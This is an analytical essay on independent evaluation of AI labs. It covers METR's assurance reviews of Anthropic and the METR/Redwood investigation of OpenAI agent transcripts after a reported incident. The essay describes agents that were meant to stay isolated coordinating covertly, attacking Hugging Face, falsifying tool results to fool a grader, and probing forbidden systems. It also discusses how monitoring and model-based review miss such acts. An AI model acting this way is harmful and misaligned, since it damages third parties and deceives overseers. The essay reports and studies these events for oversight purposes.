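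Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, is more sceptical of relying on expert judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. She argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

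The November assessment gives both sides some support. METR could not have found the 1.97 figure without private access, but other researchers can't test METR's reading of the redacted evidence or learn from it. Financial auditors also keep their working papers private, but they follow established standards, while METR had to choose its own method for measuring acceleration. If a second evaluator interpreted the same evidence separately, the result would show how much the estimate depends on METR's judgement. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, so this may be practical without publishing any secrets.

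### How much assurance the reviews give

Brundage and colleagues proposed their four AI Assurance Levels so that readers could compare how rigorous different audits are. They did not design the levels for reviews of a written argument, so METR's reviews fit them only roughly.

| Level | Main features | Closest METR work at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks of testing from outside, mostly taking the company's word | Reviews of March, May and 20 October 2026 |
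| 2 | Months of work with internal documents and interviews | Assessment of November 2026; the 2025 pilot in part |
| 3 | Continuous access for years | None |
| 4 | Methods meant to work even if the company is trying to cheat | None |

In March and May, METR saw internal material that a level 1 evaluator might not get, and it had its own test results, but it mostly relied on Anthropic's answers and summaries. For the review of 20 October, METR relied on a single internal document and did no testing of its own, so that review may not reach even level 1. During the pilot, which lasted about ten weeks, METR tried to check answers through interviews, a level 2 method, but completed only one.

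The November assessment is the closest to level 2 because METR spent eleven weeks with internal data and could question staff about it. It was narrower than a full level 2 audit because METR measured the pace of research rather than checking whether Anthropic followed its safety procedures. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa. Employee-like access could support level 3 if it continues for years.

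Brundage and colleagues want published audit reports to show clearly what the auditors examined, how much assurance they reached and what limited them. METR does much of this by listing its evidence, describing its dealings with Anthropic and opening recent reviews with a statement about redactions. A stated assurance level would help hurried readers give less weight to a review of one document than to eleven weeks of work with internal data. METR did not read an agent's raw records at length in either kind of work, although it and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did so on site at OpenAI.

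## METR and Redwood's investigation of OpenAI's agent transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into parts of the company's production systems and copied some private data.

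OpenAI then let three outsiders read the agents' records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own technical report. METR's report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

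### The records

The investigators worked from two main records. One was a copy of the message board that the agents had improvised on a server for software packages. Its 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, made up about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts (METR's word for traces), each covering one agent's run and including its chain of thought.

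Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one transcript would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people working full time would need more than 21 years to read the whole set.

Even short passages were hard to follow because agents wrote to each other in long strings of capitals and abbreviations. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" to be a project stage, and learned on their last visit that it was an agent's name.

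The transcripts also lacked timestamps for each action, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from points where an agent happened to see the current time. They tested this method by hiding known times and trying to recover them. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

### Three visits

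OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days. It invited the investigators back twice, and the records they could read grew considerably.

| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then 200 more | The full copy of the board arrived on the last day, too late for firm conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | A test showed that most of the relevant activity was missing |
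| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Nearly complete for 7–13 July |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much this search missed, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace them to the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. It estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of agent activity.

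For the third visit, OpenAI selected the transcripts of every run of the test from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, an AI agent traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. It matched six more to an agent in the selected transcripts and could not trace the last one.

Auditors check for missing payments in much the same way. One miss in 100 gives 95% confidence that the agents in the set wrote at least 95.3% of the messages, so METR's estimate of "well over 95%" is reasonable. But many transcripts had gaps or ended early, and METR thought it had only a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The test also could not detect an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting a message.

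The extra visits changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. The investigators discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of the transcripts. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their published conclusions on a partial set of transcripts that OpenAI had selected, without knowing that some were false.

### What people read and what they delegated

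The three investigators read many of the board's messages themselves, along with passages from transcripts. An AI model picked most of the passages, some were chosen at random, and OpenAI's researchers pointed out others. The investigators also spoke with nine of those researchers.

METR and Redwood gave most of the analysis to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to warn a human. For each stretch of text, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, then wrote up its conclusions, and the investigators checked what they could.

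Reading the transcripts with a model used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and turned off safety filters that had interfered with the work. Outsiders could not have read the transcripts this way without the developer's help.

The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to read, and the investigators had no time to use much of the final results from three of the twelve searches. They also found serious mistakes. One AI agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody had enough time to do the analysis themselves.

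Some results were much easier to check than others. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten passages, few enough to read, and between three and six were genuine. None of those agents alerted anyone. METR also reports that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Reading a few passages cannot show which figure is better, because that depends on what counts as interest.

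### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool results that agents had falsified.

The investigators' first search for deception missed the tampering. They found examples while following up on the results of that search, then had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for tampering. In one clear case, the recorded result did not fit the command, and the agent explained why in its chain of thought. METR found no sign that agents had manipulated their chains of thought, so these were useful for checking the rest of the transcript.

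The agents wanted to deceive an automated grader that they believed would read their transcripts. OpenAI had not in fact set up such a grader. METR worded its confidence differently for each kind of tampering:

| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Did agents falsify some results? | Yes, with clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts |
| Did the search find every case? | Probably not, since it missed several that the investigators knew about |
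| Was any of the falsification subtle or extensive? | They found only small, obvious tests but could not rule it out |
| Did agents delete or rewrite earlier entries? | They found no success but could not rule it out |
| Did agents alter the copy of the message board? | Unlikely, but not ruled out |

METR argued that agents capable of extensive, invisible falsification would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind, and it saw none. The argument is sensible, but it relies on the same model to notice such attempts, and model readers often missed careful alterations in the *HEARSAY* experiments.

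Searching the transcripts again with a different model could have helped to estimate how many cases the first model missed. Suppose the second model had found 80 falsified transcripts, 60 of which were among the 96. The first model would then have caught 75% of the cases the second one found, which suggests a total of about 128 (96 / 0.75). The true number could be higher, because both models would tend to miss the subtlest cases.

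Comparing the transcripts with a separate record would be a better check than having another reader review them. The message board was a poor record for this purpose because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the server. Hugging Face's own logs were outside OpenAI's control and mostly outside its agents' control. If an agent had hidden a command aimed at Hugging Face, those logs might still contain the request.

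### A reader that took part in the attack

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack. METR attributes about 5% of the agents involved to it and the rest to an unreleased research model. The investigators had a problem similar to that of an audit firm that asks a member of the payments team to choose which payments to test, which firms normally avoid.

METR describes an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The agent analysing the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first account might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

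The investigators saw no specific evidence that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. The problem can also arise without deliberate deception. A model may find the attacking agents' reasoning sensible because it tends to reason the same way.

This matters more for some findings than others. Most of the message count came from fixed text-matching rules, which a person can check. But METR also reports that agents very rarely reasoned about deceiving humans, which is what an overly charitable reader would find. An openly available model from another developer could have searched the transcripts again on OpenAI's machines, without the transcripts leaving the company.

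### Two accounts of the same incident

OpenAI emphasises in its technical report that the agents were trying to steal solutions to their test. METR concluded that most were trying to learn how the grader worked. Greenblatt writes that the agents had found a universal cheat within four hours, so getting answers was no longer their main problem. They kept going because they thought the grader would also check how they had obtained their answers.

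To study motives, the investigators had the model label 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. It judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60% and the solutions or runs for about 30%. Nobody had time to check the labels carefully. Still, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes agents reasoning about the grader, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions would not stop an agent that wants to fool the grader.

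The accounts of tampering are harder to reconcile. In its technical report, OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found false results in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI's review missed the cases METR found. OpenAI had reviewed METR's drafts, but METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not raise the discrepancy.

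The investigators' remit did not cover most of what OpenAI discloses about its own conduct. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a similar board, and they advised that the test did not need to stop. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) focuses on these missed signals. OpenAI also traced the agents' behaviour to training, where it found that agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to use.

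METR could not verify OpenAI's admissions of failure or its claim that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The admissions deserve more trust than the claim, because OpenAI had little reason to invent its own failures.

### Scope and terms

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It explained that agents first gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The period excludes the training runs in May in which agents began using message boards, and the week after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

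METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI suggested one of them, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to that behaviour. The safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version had more than 100 verbatim passages from the agents' chains of thought, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from removals disclosed in the report.

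METR also disclosed that the investigators worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions. Readers could not have seen this pressure for themselves. Disclosing it helps them judge the report's tone but does not show which passages would have been different without it.

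One commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, criticized OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and suggested that the law should require this if companies do not offer it. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, another LessWrong post, argues that the public learned of the failures inside OpenAI only because the agents had attacked another company, and may never learn the full story.

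OpenAI calls the investigation independent. That is a fair description of how the investigators reached their conclusions, but a much less accurate one of how the period covered and the subjects excluded were decided. OpenAI also calls the attack a "warning shot" that should never have occurred. It accepts that some early signals should have prompted a faster response and says it is still reviewing why they did not. To its credit, after the investigators wrote that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them most of what they then requested.

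### A fuller investigation

METR had proposed a more ambitious arrangement in July, before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to track incidents in which agents misbehave, and independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The investigations would cover what drove the agents, which parts of training had produced the behaviour, and whether the company's remedies would work.

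| METR's proposal | The August investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts or the test environments | Nearly complete transcripts for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months of work for a full investigation | Six days on site, with writing in between |

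For a still more thorough investigation, METR suggested retraining a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This could show what caused the behaviour, whereas a transcript can only show what an agent did and how it explained itself. Retraining would be expensive, and only the developer could easily do it.

METR accepted that narrower investigations could provide basic facts sooner, and the August one did so within a month. The investigators spent six days on site, far less than the months that even the second of the four AI Assurance Levels would take. But a longer stay alone would not have let them test whether the research model would do something worse in other circumstances, because OpenAI had shut it down and barred its own researchers from using it. OpenAI has kept copies of the model in restricted storage, so outsiders could still run those tests if OpenAI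 let them.
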